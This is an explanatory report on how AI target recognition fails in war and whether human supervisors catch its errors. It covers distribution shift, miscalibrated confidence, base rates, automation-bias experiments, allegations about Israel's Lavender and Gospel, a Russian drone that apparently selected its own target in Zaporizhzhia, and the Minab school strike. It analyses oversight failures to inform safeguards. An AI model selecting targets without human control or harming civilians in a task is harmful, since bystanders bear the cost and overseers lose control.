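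Merging also makes it easier for the tracker to swap two people's labels. For example, an operator might designate a man walking east, who then meets a second man walking west. For a second or two, the recogniser returns one box for both men. Without separate measurements, the tracker predicts that each man will keep walking in the same direction, but both turn back. When two boxes reappear, the tracker gives the designated man's label to the man on the east side, who is now the second man.

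A test of the recogniser alone would not reveal the swap. Some trackers also compare appearance, such as the colour of clothing, but that helps little when people dress alike or fill only a few pixels. A swap is especially serious when a person chooses the target and software controls the weapon's final approach, because the software then steers the weapon towards someone the operator never chose.

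With each gap in detection, the software is more likely to switch to the wrong target. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson says that Maven's first algorithms in Somalia examined each video frame separately, so their markings flickered on and off. They also marked far too many things, and the analysts soon stopped using them. In later work at sea, spray on a lens sometimes interrupted the tracking of a ship. If only one ship is in view, the software can pick it up again with little risk of confusion. The risk is greater in a crowd, where there are many people it could pick up instead.

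### Background cues and unfamiliar conditions

Training reinforces any pattern that helps predict the label, even one outside the object. If most of the military trucks in the training pictures stand on dirt tracks beside tents, the recogniser may rely partly on the dirt and the tents. It will still do well on test pictures from the same collection, because they share those backgrounds. But it may miss a military truck on a city street, or mistake a farmer's lorry beside a row of tents for one.

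In flight tests by Sarmah and colleagues, the detector missed people standing near banners, tables and signs, and some people whose clothing contrasted little with the grass beneath them. The researchers inferred the background's role by looking at the pictures. Photographing the same people in the same poses against different backgrounds would be a firmer test. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) offers related evidence from heat maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that influenced the answer. In unfamiliar conditions, existing methods gave confident wrong answers based on irrelevant patterns.

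Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained and tested on and the data it receives in use. A new season, sensor, city or camera angle can cause it. Onyenweaku and colleagues trained a detector on KITTI, a set of German road scenes, and tested it on 350 street pictures from Lagos, Nigeria, that they had labelled themselves. Its average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that combines false alarms and misses over many thresholds, fell from 0.88 to 0.45.

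A second detector trained on CityPersons, whose pictures also come mostly from German cities, scored 0.74 on the same Lagos pictures, so the distance between Germany and Nigeria does not by itself explain the first detector's score. The two training sets differ in size, in the density of people and in how annotators drew the boxes, and the study cannot separate these effects. It does show that a good score on pictures from the places where a detector was trained is a poor guide to its score elsewhere, and that the choice of training pictures can greatly affect performance.

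When scenes differ from a recogniser's training data (distribution shift), most of its errors may be missed objects. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers trained a detector on one set of driving pictures and tested it on another, using thresholds chosen on data from the first set. At those thresholds, most of the detector's errors were objects it failed to report. A weapon that made the same kind of error near civilians would undercount the people around its target.

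Military recognisers face the same difficulty. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Maven's algorithms were not adapted to the country, to snow or to tanks. American staff gathered more satellite pictures and had Microsoft and Amazon retrain the algorithms overnight, using the long column of Russian tanks outside Kyiv. Retraining can therefore correct errors caused by a shift, if somebody notices it and has enough labelled examples. The column supplied many examples of tanks in the open, but recent examples of civilians sheltering in a particular town are likely to be much scarcer.

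Deliberate deception adds to these problems. Ihor Matviyuk, director of a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets at the front because they are camouflaged.

### Confidence scores that stay high when the model is wrong

An operator can use confidence scores to spot these failures only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the reports are right. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors in unfamiliar conditions, finds that calibration often fails in such conditions. It can also fail unevenly, depending on an object's class, size and place in the picture, so scores might remain trustworthy for nearby cars but become meaningless for distant people.

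The score comes from the same calculation as the label, so it can be wrong in the same way. During training, the program adjusts the network until the correct class scores highly on each example. That calculation does not normally measure how closely a new picture resembles the training pictures. If a market stall under a tarpaulin shares enough edges and colours with a covered truck, the network will give it the same score it would give a truck.

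An experimental US Air Force targeting AI had this problem in 2021. Major General Daniel Simpson told Defense One, as Military Times recounts, that it was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions, while its stated confidence was 90 per cent. At that confidence, one report in ten should have been wrong, but about three in four were. Simpson blamed the training data. A stricter confidence threshold would have helped little, because the wrong reports had high scores too.

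Engineers can correct a trained recogniser's confidence scores by collecting labelled pictures, checking how often detections scored 0.9 are right, and adjusting the scale to match. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) studied detectors that locate objects in three dimensions for driverless vehicles, and found that standard corrections of this kind fail to adapt when conditions change. Their alternative also measures how close a scene is to the training data and adjusts the score accordingly. It gave more reliable scores than the standard corrections in both familiar and unfamiliar conditions, but that doesn't show the scores are reliable enough for a weapon.

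Even perfectly corrected confidence scores would leave two gaps. First, correcting the scores does not reduce the number of errors. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* cites an experiment on street pictures with added fog, in which recalibration improved the confidence scores but the detector still placed objects less accurately. Better scores are useful if the designers have made the software abstain when its confidence is low. Second, only reported objects have scores. If the recogniser misses a person, that person has no box or score, so nothing on the operator's screen is marked as doubtful.

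### Rare targets among many bystanders

Even if a recogniser's error rates were no higher in a crowd, it would raise more false alarms there because there are more non-targets to misidentify. Suppose it surveys 10,000 people and objects in a town, of which 10 are true targets. If it finds 90 per cent of the targets and raises false alarms on 1 per cent of everything else, it will report 9 real targets and about 100 false ones. Its precision, the share of its reports that are correct, is then about 8 per cent.

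Statisticians call the share of true targets in the scene the base rate. The general formula is

precision = (detection rate × targets) ÷ (detection rate × targets + false-alarm rate × non-targets).

When non-targets outnumber targets by about a thousand to one, precision depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. Cutting that rate tenfold, to 0.1 per cent, still leaves about 10 false reports beside the 9 real ones, so precision is only about 47 per cent. To reach 90 per cent, the recogniser could raise only one false alarm in the whole town.

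Developers often test on collections with a far higher proportion of targets than a real street, sometimes as many targets as non-targets. This is useful for measuring how well the software finds targets, but it makes the software's reports look much more trustworthy than they will be in use. The table shows results for the same recogniser, with 90 per cent detection and 1 per cent false alarms, in scenes with different proportions of targets.

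| True targets among 10,000 objects | Real targets reported | False alarms | Precision | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (balanced test set) | 4,500 | 50 | 98.9% | 94.5% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 90.9% | 98.1% |
| 100 | 90 | 99 | 47.6% | 98.9% |
| 10 (crowded town) | 9 | 100 | 8.3% | 99.0% |

Overall accuracy rises even as precision falls sharply, because nearly every object in the town is a civilian one that the recogniser correctly ignores, and these easy successes far outnumber the hundred mistakes. A program that never reported anything would be 99.9 per cent accurate.

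*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025), a study of aircraft safety from NASA's Ames Research Center, states that a learned model's probability of failure is the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs on which it gives a wrong answer. That probability therefore depends on the operational profile, which is the range of situations a system meets and how often each occurs. The same model has a different probability of failure over a town than over a desert.

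Pai also points out that a model which has stopped learning always gives the same answer to the same input. This makes a second look less useful as a check. A parked bus looks much the same in one frame as in the next, so a recogniser that mislabels it once will probably do so again. If the errors in the two looks were independent, requiring both to agree would cut the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent and raise precision in the town to about 89 per cent. Looking from another angle or with a different sensor helps to the extent that the new view produces different errors.

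In practice, armies rarely point a recogniser at a random town. Intelligence has usually narrowed the search, which raises the base rate, and the table shows how much that helps. Military planners used the same reasoning with Manson. They would accept a recogniser that is too unreliable for a city if it were used in a zone of open sea that civilian ships have had time to leave, because most of what remains there is hostile. This argument depends on the civilian ships actually having left.

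The example is also favourable to the recogniser because it spreads false alarms evenly. In practice, they will probably fall on whatever looks most like the target. If a recogniser mistakes water tankers for fuel trucks, most of the false alarms will be water tankers, and their drivers will bear nearly all of the risk.

### Project Maven's published accuracy

Very few accuracy figures for military recognisers are public, and the best known concern Maven. Military Times reports that Maven identifies objects correctly roughly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and that Maven's accuracy falls below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. It attributes these numbers to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. York (2024), in *NYT*, a Kyiv Independent summary of American press reports, gives the same comparison for tanks only, reporting that soldiers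 correctly identify a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven does so closer to 60 per cent of the time, and 30 per cent in snow.

The two accounts differ on whether the figures cover all objects or only tanks. Neither reports how soldiers performed in snow, so the gap between people and software in the worst conditions is unknown. Neither defines accuracy. If 60 per cent is the share of tanks that Maven found, it doesn't measure how many tractors and buses Maven reported as tanks, which matters most to bystanders. Without a false-alarm rate, nobody can work out Maven's precision in a town.

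Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing Defense One, gives an older and higher figure of about 80 per cent for people, vehicles and types of building, a week after Maven's first combat trials began in the Middle East in late 2017. The difference does not mean that Maven deteriorated, because the early algorithm analysed video from one type of drone and used broad classes, while the later figures cover several kinds of imagery and, at least in York's account, a specific type of vehicle in another climate.

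The 2024 figures are also ageing. Manson says the algorithms improved through their use in support of Ukraine, but she gives no percentage, and Military Times still relied on the Bloomberg numbers when it covered the 2026 Iran war. However, she says automatic target recognition on board drones "has not been successful".

According to GZERO Media (2026), which cites Manson, the wider Maven system could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. If 1 per cent of 5,000 targets were wrong, there would be 50 wrong targets a day. The true share of wrong targets is not public, and the targets are based on many sources besides the recogniser.

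### What appearance cannot show

Better cameras and more training data should reduce most of the errors described so far, but they would not enable the software to identify who may lawfully be attacked. That depends on people's status and what they are doing, much of which cannot be seen. For example, a man with a rifle may be a soldier, a policeman or a shepherd, and a woman with a telephone may be calling her family or directing artillery.

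*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a US strike near the Syrian village of Barisha in October 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. It reports that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack on it. The survivor, who lost an arm, said that he and the two friends who died were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. If his account and Shabibi's are both right, the recogniser correctly reported a vehicle and made no error by any of the measures above.

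The law of war also protects fighters who surrender or are too badly wounded to keep fighting. They look the same as before, so a recogniser that identifies soldiers by appearance will keep reporting them as soldiers. A recogniser trained mainly on upright people may well also fail to detect the wounded, though this is an inference and not a measured result. Street pictures contain few people lying on the ground, and the detectors in *Beyond Overall Accuracy* were sensitive even to whether a pedestrian's legs were together.

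Software could learn some visible signs of surrender, such as raised hands or a white cloth. It would need a clear image of them before the weapon arrives, even at a distance where a hand may be a pixel or two wide. Wounds are harder to recognise, because a soldier who can no longer fight and a soldier taking aim may both be lying still on the ground.

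## Can a human supervisor catch the error in time?

If a recogniser cannot tell a soldier from a shepherd, someone else has to. Militaries usually give this job to a person, who either approves each target before the strike or watches the weapon and stops it if something goes wrong. How well this protects bystanders depends on the catch rate, which is the share of wrong targets that the supervisor rejects in time:

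errors that pass = false alarms × (1 − catch rate).

In the example of the crowded town, a recogniser reported 9 real targets and 100 false ones. A supervisor who catches 90 per cent of the false ones approves the other 10. Even if the supervisor also approves all 9 real targets, more than half of the 19 approved targets are wrong. For only one in ten approved targets to be wrong, the supervisor would have to catch 99 of the 100 false ones.

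The catch rate can also change with the workload. Suppose the software delivers ten times as many reports, with the same proportion of them false, and the supervisor, now in a hurry, catches only 70 per cent of the false ones. Then 300 of 1,000 false alarms get through, 30 times as many as before.

### What a supervisor needs

A supervisor first needs enough time to check the target. In accounts of Israeli targeting in Gaza, one check took anywhere from 20 seconds to five hours. For one person checking the town's 109 reports, that would mean 36 minutes at 20 seconds each, about five and a half hours at three minutes each, or 545 hours at five hours each. When a weapon is about to fire or is already in flight, the supervisor has only the time left before impact. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had about a minute.

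Extra time is little help to a supervisor without independent information. If the supervisor sees only the picture the recogniser used, with a box around the supposed truck, whatever misled the recogniser may mislead the supervisor too. A second source isn't always independent. For example, a phone's location and its owner's chat groups both mislead if the owner has lent the phone to a cousin.

Suppose each independent source would wrongly confirm one false target in ten. Of 100 false targets, all would pass if nobody checked, ten would pass a rule that requires confirmation from one source, and one would pass a rule that requires two.

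A supervisor also has to know when the software is likely to be wrong, for instance in snow or in a city unlike those in its training pictures. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) gives an invented example from air traffic control, in which an AI assistant recommends where to fit an unplanned landing into the schedule. The assistant is no help if the controller can't understand the recommendation in time. If this happens repeatedly, the controller may start ignoring the assistant or following it without understanding it. A recommendation that keeps changing causes similar trouble, and so would recognition software that keeps switching a vehicle's label between "truck" and "bus".

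Finally, the supervisor needs a working means to intervene, because a stop command is useless if the radio link has failed. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, cites a US Navy test at sea in which a drone was out of human control for three minutes and caused a tugboat to capsize. The Coast Guard rescued the tug's captain.

### Automation bias

Even a supervisor with all of these things may trust the software too much. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system, which can lead people to favour its output even when other information contradicts it. Researchers distinguish two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a bus that the software has labelled a military truck. In an error of omission,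 a person fails to act because the software gave no alert, for example by overlooking a family that the recogniser missed. The opposite problem is algorithm aversion, in which people reject correct advice.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin report what they call the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, judged from pictures whether each aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. Three features, including the taper of the wings and the shape of the tail, distinguished the two sides' aircraft.

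After five practice rounds, each cadet did ten timed rounds, with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. The cadet gave an answer, usually received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then keep or change the answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in nine countries in 2022.

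The main results come from the easier rounds, in which a careful look at the picture was enough to find the answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, and civilians in 9.0 per cent. These figures include rounds in which the AI was right, so they understate the risk when it is wrong. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the researchers estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent. This implies that cadets caught at most 92 per cent of the AI's errors and civilians at most 82 per cent. The true rates are lower because some participants who did not switch had been wrong from the start.

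Both groups also appear to have rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of the easier rounds, but this figure probably exaggerates their distrust. The analysis covers 516 cadet rounds, almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which cadets would have received AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who kept a correct first answer would then count as having rejected the advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

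It is less clear why the cadets resisted wrong advice better. They knew more about AI and scored 77 per cent in practice. The civilians scored 52 per cent, which is close to guessing when there are two possible answers, and someone who is guessing has no basis for rejecting the software's advice. However, neither practice scores nor AI background predicted who followed wrong advice once the researchers had accounted for the difference between the groups. The researchers did not assign anyone to training, so the experiment cannot show that training was the reason. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that training could be effective, but that the cadets' own training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

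An earlier study suggests that a short introductory course might even do harm, because people who know only a little about AI may be the most likely to over-rely on it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults, the group from which the 702 civilians were later drawn. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most.

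Real supervisors would also face pressures that neither experiment created. Nobody died if a participant was wrong, no commander was waiting for an answer, and ten rounds are too few to cause much fatigue. The West Point study also could not measure errors of omission, which are the errors that matter when a recogniser misses bystanders.

### Checks that make supervision work better

Participants in the West Point experiment had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, which probably helped them. An analyst who sees the software's label first has less reason to form an independent view. In research reviewed by Kahn and colleagues, the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. A targeting program could do this by hiding its label until the analyst has recorded an identification.

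Explanations are less dependable. The same research finds that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. For example, if the software labels a vehicle a military truck and highlights its wheels as the reason, the analyst may feel reassured even though buses also have wheels.

Information about testing looks more useful. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the researchers described an adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing. The description made little difference to the civilians. The cadets' response helps only if the description is true, because a supervisor told that an unreliable recogniser has passed extensive tests will trust it more.

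A better recogniser can also make its supervisor less watchful. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with software that was consistently very accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. If engineers halve the false alarms from 100 to 50, but the supervisor then catches only 80 per cent of them instead of 90, ten still get through, the same number as before.

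Larwood and colleagues suggest that organisations monitor operators for unusual patterns in the decisions they accept. An analyst who approves every suggestion within seconds deserves a closer look, though a high approval rate could also mean the suggestions were good.

### Lavender and Gospel

The best-known public accounts of people approving software's suggestions on a large scale concern two Israeli systems. Habsora, or "the Gospel", suggests buildings and other physical objects to analysts as targets. Lavender holds information about people. Israel's military acknowledges both. In November 2023 it announced that the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets in Gaza, according to a Washington Post investigation republished by the NZ Herald.

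Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that analysts had produced 50 targets a year in Gaza before the Gospel, which produced 100 in a day during the fighting of May 2021. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that his figures count proposed targets and do not show that strikes increased by the same factor.

The most serious allegations come from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, whose accounts +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published in April 2024. In an extract on Longreads, *Lavender the AI Machine Directing Israel's Bombing Spree in Gaza* (2024), one source says that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp". Israel's military, the IDF (2024), rejects this account in an explanation that it last updated in October 2026.

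| Allegation | Who made it | The military's position |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war | Officers who spoke to +972 and Local Call | Lavender is a database, and nobody becomes a lawful target merely by being in it |
| About one identification in ten was wrong | The same officers, describing an internal assessment | The tools reduce the risk of error |
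| A check took about 20 seconds | One officer, describing his or her own practice | Analysts must examine each suggestion independently |
| A check took between three minutes and five hours | The Washington Post's account of the target centre | The same |
| The rule requiring two human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction fell to one | Two people who spoke to the Post | Neither tool may be the sole basis for a target |
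| At times the only check was that the target was male | One person who spoke to the Post, and an officer who spoke to +972 | The same |

The IDF told the Guardian that Lavender is "not a system, but simply a database", and that the military does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one. But three people told the Post that Lavender scores how likely each person is to belong to a militant group, and that sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, or often changing phones and addresses, could raise the score. Lavender could be a database and still hold these scores if other software calculated them. The military's denial that it uses AI to predict membership still directly contradicts the Post's sources.

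The accounts of how carefully people checked targets conflict less than they seem to. The military describes its rules, while the officers describe what they did or saw, some of it in the first weeks of the war. An officer can spend 20 seconds on a target even if the rules require an independent examination, so neither account disproves the other.

The 20-second figure is also less well supported than its fame suggests. It comes from one officer, and Kahn and colleagues, citing the Post, think the early reports of approval within seconds are probably incorrect. But the Post's article also includes a soldier's claim that poorly trained troops sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions. So two news investigations support the claim that checks were sometimes minimal, though both relied on anonymous sources, some of whom may be the same people.

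An officer who checks only that a target is male can catch an error only when the person wrongly marked is a woman. Wrongly marked men pass however long the officer spends on the check, so the lack of independent information matters more here than the lack of time.

No outsider has audited the 10 per cent figure, and a scoring system's error rate depends on the threshold that commanders accept. If that rate applied to all 37,000 people, about 3,700 would have been wrongly marked. Nobody can work out from the published accounts how many of them were later removed by reviewers, or how many died.

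According to the Post, a former senior official said that reports to top leaders did not distinguish an algorithm's findings from an analyst's, so readers could not know which ones needed extra scrutiny. The Post also reported a soldier's description of a program that estimated how many people remained in about 50 buildings by comparing the number of phones connected to a nearby mast with the number of residents. If occupancy was 25 per cent or less, the program showed green, which meant that the building could go to a commander for a decision. A commander who saw only the green light could not have known that the estimate took no account of phones that were switched off, or of children without phones.

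*NAZA*, a documentary by Yuval Abraham and Rachel Szor that premiered in September 2026, added testimony from 24 anonymous soldiers and intelligence staff. WBOI's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026) notes that much of the film's material had appeared earlier. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* objects that the film-makers did not independently verify the testimony or seek the military's response before release. It adds that the interviewees discuss different subjects, so they are not 24 witnesses to the same practice.

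According to Fabian's *Distorted, misleading, and disingenuous*, the military also replied that most interviewees knew only the early intelligence stages. This is a fair point, because someone who proposes targets may never learn which ones a commander rejects. But later reviewers can correct only what they can see, and the Post's sources describe commanders who received findings without being told where they came from.

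### Does approval survive a faster pace?

The military argues that an analyst, an intelligence officer and a commander all review each suggestion before a strike, and that software leaves people more time for judgement by sorting the files. The West Point results give this argument some support, since the cadets resisted most of the wrong advice when they could check it themselves.

Critics answer that human approval becomes a formality as the pace of targeting rises. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that little can be learned from a signature when software produces thousands of targets and people approve them in seconds. He cites the Israeli military's statement that it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war. Hehir makes a similar argument about Iran in 2026, where the United States and Israel claimed 4,000 targets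 in four days.

A high number of strikes does not by itself prove that the checks were hasty, so critics also need evidence about the checks themselves. Israel struck 15,000 targets, about 430 a day, and the Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock. If each soldier worked eight hours a day, the centre had more than five working hours for every target struck. That is an upper limit, because many of the staff had other duties and they also had to examine proposals that never led to a strike.

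Using the Maven system, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000, according to research that Kahn and colleagues cite. Bystanders may have lost little protection if the software mostly replaced the work of moving files between offices, but they would have lost much more if it replaced the people who used to question whether a target was real.

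The reported change to Israel's two-source rule is the critics' strongest evidence. If the Post's sources are right, the military relaxed a check just as demand for targets rose, when a supervisor most needs a fixed rule. Human approval can still protect bystanders, but the change suggests that it is only as reliable as the checks behind it, and that commanders may cut those checks under pressure.

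An exercise could test the two positions by planting known false targets among real ones, varying how fast targets arrive, and counting how many false ones the staff reject. As the pace rises towards wartime levels, the catch rate should hold steady if approval is a dependable safeguard and fall sharply if the critics are right. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) shows that large studies of such staff are possible. It analysed over 60,000 assessments of uncertainty by nearly 2,000 military and civilian national-security officials, though it did not test how they respond to AI advice.

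Records from real operations would show whether staff behave the same way in war. Investigators would need to know how long the reviewer spent on each proposal, which sources they consulted, what they decided, and what later turned out to be true. Rejection rates alone would not be enough, because a reviewer who rejects 1 per cent of proposals may be careless or may have excellent software. The records would also have to note where AI contributed. According to Hehir, when asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the US defence department said it could not determine whether AI had played a part.

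## Which strikes on civilians have been traced to AI targeting?

Outsiders cannot check the Pentagon's answer about Iraq. More evidence is available on two attacks from 2026, one near a petrol station in Ukraine and one on a school in Iran. Software played some part in both, but neither case shows recognition software mistaking civilians for a military target, the error one would expect from the laboratory results. An alleged attack by autonomous drones in Libya and an accident during a US Navy test are weaker cases.

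### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

On 6 July 2026, about six small Russian drones flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line. One hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii.

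In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (The New York Times, 24 August), Kramer (2026) cited Ukrainian drone experts, military commanders and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. They said that operators had programmed the drone to fly to that particular station, and that once it was close it selected an exact target by itself, most likely the propane tanks.

The Ukrainians first suspected autonomy because the drones carried video cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator, and none of the group was transmitting. That makes a pilot on a radio link very unlikely, but an older kind of drone, which flies to coordinates entered before launch, also needs no pilot and does not choose its target. The onboard computer, a Jetson Orin, narrows the possibilities only a little. It is a small Nvidia machine that costs a few hundred dollars and has turned up in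 several types of Russian weapon. As Hindustan Times points out, a drone whose operator designates the target can carry the same airframe, camera and computer as one that selects its own.

The best evidence came from the drone's unencrypted computer memory. Ukrainian officials said it contained terrain images, which the drone could compare with its camera's view to stay on course, and code showing what kinds of object it had been trained to recognise and attack, such as propane tanks. A drone flying to fixed coordinates would not need that code. A drone with an operator might use it to track an object the operator had picked, but this one had no link to an operator. The best explanation is therefore that the drone selected its target autonomously.

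These files show what the drone's makers prepared it to do. To establish what it did in its last seconds, an investigator would also need the camera frames from the final approach, the objects the recogniser labelled in them, and the steering commands that followed. None of the main published accounts describes such a record, which is presumably why the officials call the propane tanks only the "most likely" target.

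The physical evidence is also incomplete. Ukrainian officials showed reporters debris from two drones that had apparently failed to explode, but the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article, as Meduza, a Russian news outlet in exile, notes. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its products. The public depends on Ukrainian officials and experts for the contents of the files. They had good access to the evidence, but their country is at war with Russia, which owned the drone.

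The Ukrainian account, even if fully accurate, describes a miss rather than a recognition error. The Insider reports that the drone failed to manoeuvre around a building near the station. The immediate cause of the three deaths therefore resembles that of a shell landing short. Nobody has established why the drone missed. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told Kramer that it had learned to track objects in virtual reality, and simulated streets may have prepared it badly for real ones. But a bug in the navigation code or a gust of wind could have caused the same damage.

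It seems doubtful that the people who aimed this drone can defend the strike as a miss at a lawful target. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia has been aiming its test drones at pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations, as well as at military recruitment centres, and it is unclear why. Fuel can be a lawful target when it supplies an army. But if this station was purely civilian, they sent a weapon into a city to find and destroy a civilian object, and a more accurate drone would have done so more reliably. A direct hit on propane tanks might have killed more people than the miss did. In that case, the strike also fits the fifth cause, in which the software does what its users want.

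A Russian drone almost certainly killed three civilians, and it very likely had no pilot. It is reasonable to infer from the code that the drone selected the propane tanks. Some later accounts do not make these distinctions. *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, reports that the drone "independently selected and struck a gas station" and counts the strike among the first "confirmed" cases of its kind. According to Kramer, people selected the station and the drone struck a wall.

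### Minab, 28 February 2026

On the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation, reports that the strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, and that no other American targeting error this century has killed as many children.

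There is no final count. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) reports that the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found that at least 156 people died. Reuters (2026) had earlier quoted a figure of 150 students from Iran's ambassador. A third figure, 168, comes from Iranian state media. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* treats it as the total, while KEYT, a Californian television station, gives it as the number of children, plus 14 adults.

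Critics suspected AI within days of the school strike. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) links their suspicion to reports that the US military had used Anthropic's language model, Claude, in capturing Venezuela's president, and to a public quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Claude was also part of the Maven Smart System, the targeting software Palantir supplies to the US military. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to question how far the military was relying on AI in Iran. All this gave critics reason to suspect AI, but it did not show how the school came to be hit.

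By mid-March, Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, were blaming the people who gather intelligence and build target lists years in advance. They said the compound would have been a "deliberate" target, meaning a fixed site that planners select ahead of time, and had probably been on a list kept by Central Command (CENTCOM), the US military headquarters for the Middle East. If so, software did not have to recognise the building, because the military already believed it knew what it was.

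Commercial satellite pictures show that this belief was wrong. By 2017, according to the Los Angeles Times, builders appear to have finished the walls and entrances that separated the school from the base. A picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. In 2019 an American analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. According to The Decoder, analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry.

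Albergotti argues that AI would probably have avoided this mistake, since a simple internet search could have revealed the school. He also describes computer vision software that might have helped by comparing old and new satellite pictures pixel by pixel. But in the usual procedure, human reviewers request this comparison only if they have already noticed something odd about a site, so it is least likely to happen when everyone is confident and wrong. Nobody has established whether they requested one for Minab.

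In September, the Bloomberg investigation attributed a larger role to software. Officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry said that the site was entered into Maven with its old classification and came out among the recommended targets for the first day. Staff had spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets in past conflicts, but with Maven much of that work took several minutes. Some CENTCOM staff had expected the program to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence shows its software was at fault.

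The accounts from March and September are compatible. Old data explains how a school came to be on the list, and misplaced trust in Maven helps explain why nobody removed it. If the officials are right, this was an error of omission due to automation bias, because people failed to look further when the software raised no alarm. Such an error does not require a malfunction. According to Palantir's description of its own responsibilities, Maven was working as intended, and the staff expected a warning that it was never meant to give. The company has since added a function that re-examines the underlying intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target, and the function has caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the matter. Such a check was therefore feasible, but it is unknown whether it would have caught this error.

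Other safeguards were missing. The Pentagon had cut several of its teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90 per cent, and CENTCOM's had gone from ten people to one. None of these staff reviewed the Minab site. It remains unclear whether anyone started target vetting, an optional military procedure for checking the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued in March that the reported use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. An attacker must take these precautions whether or not software is involved.

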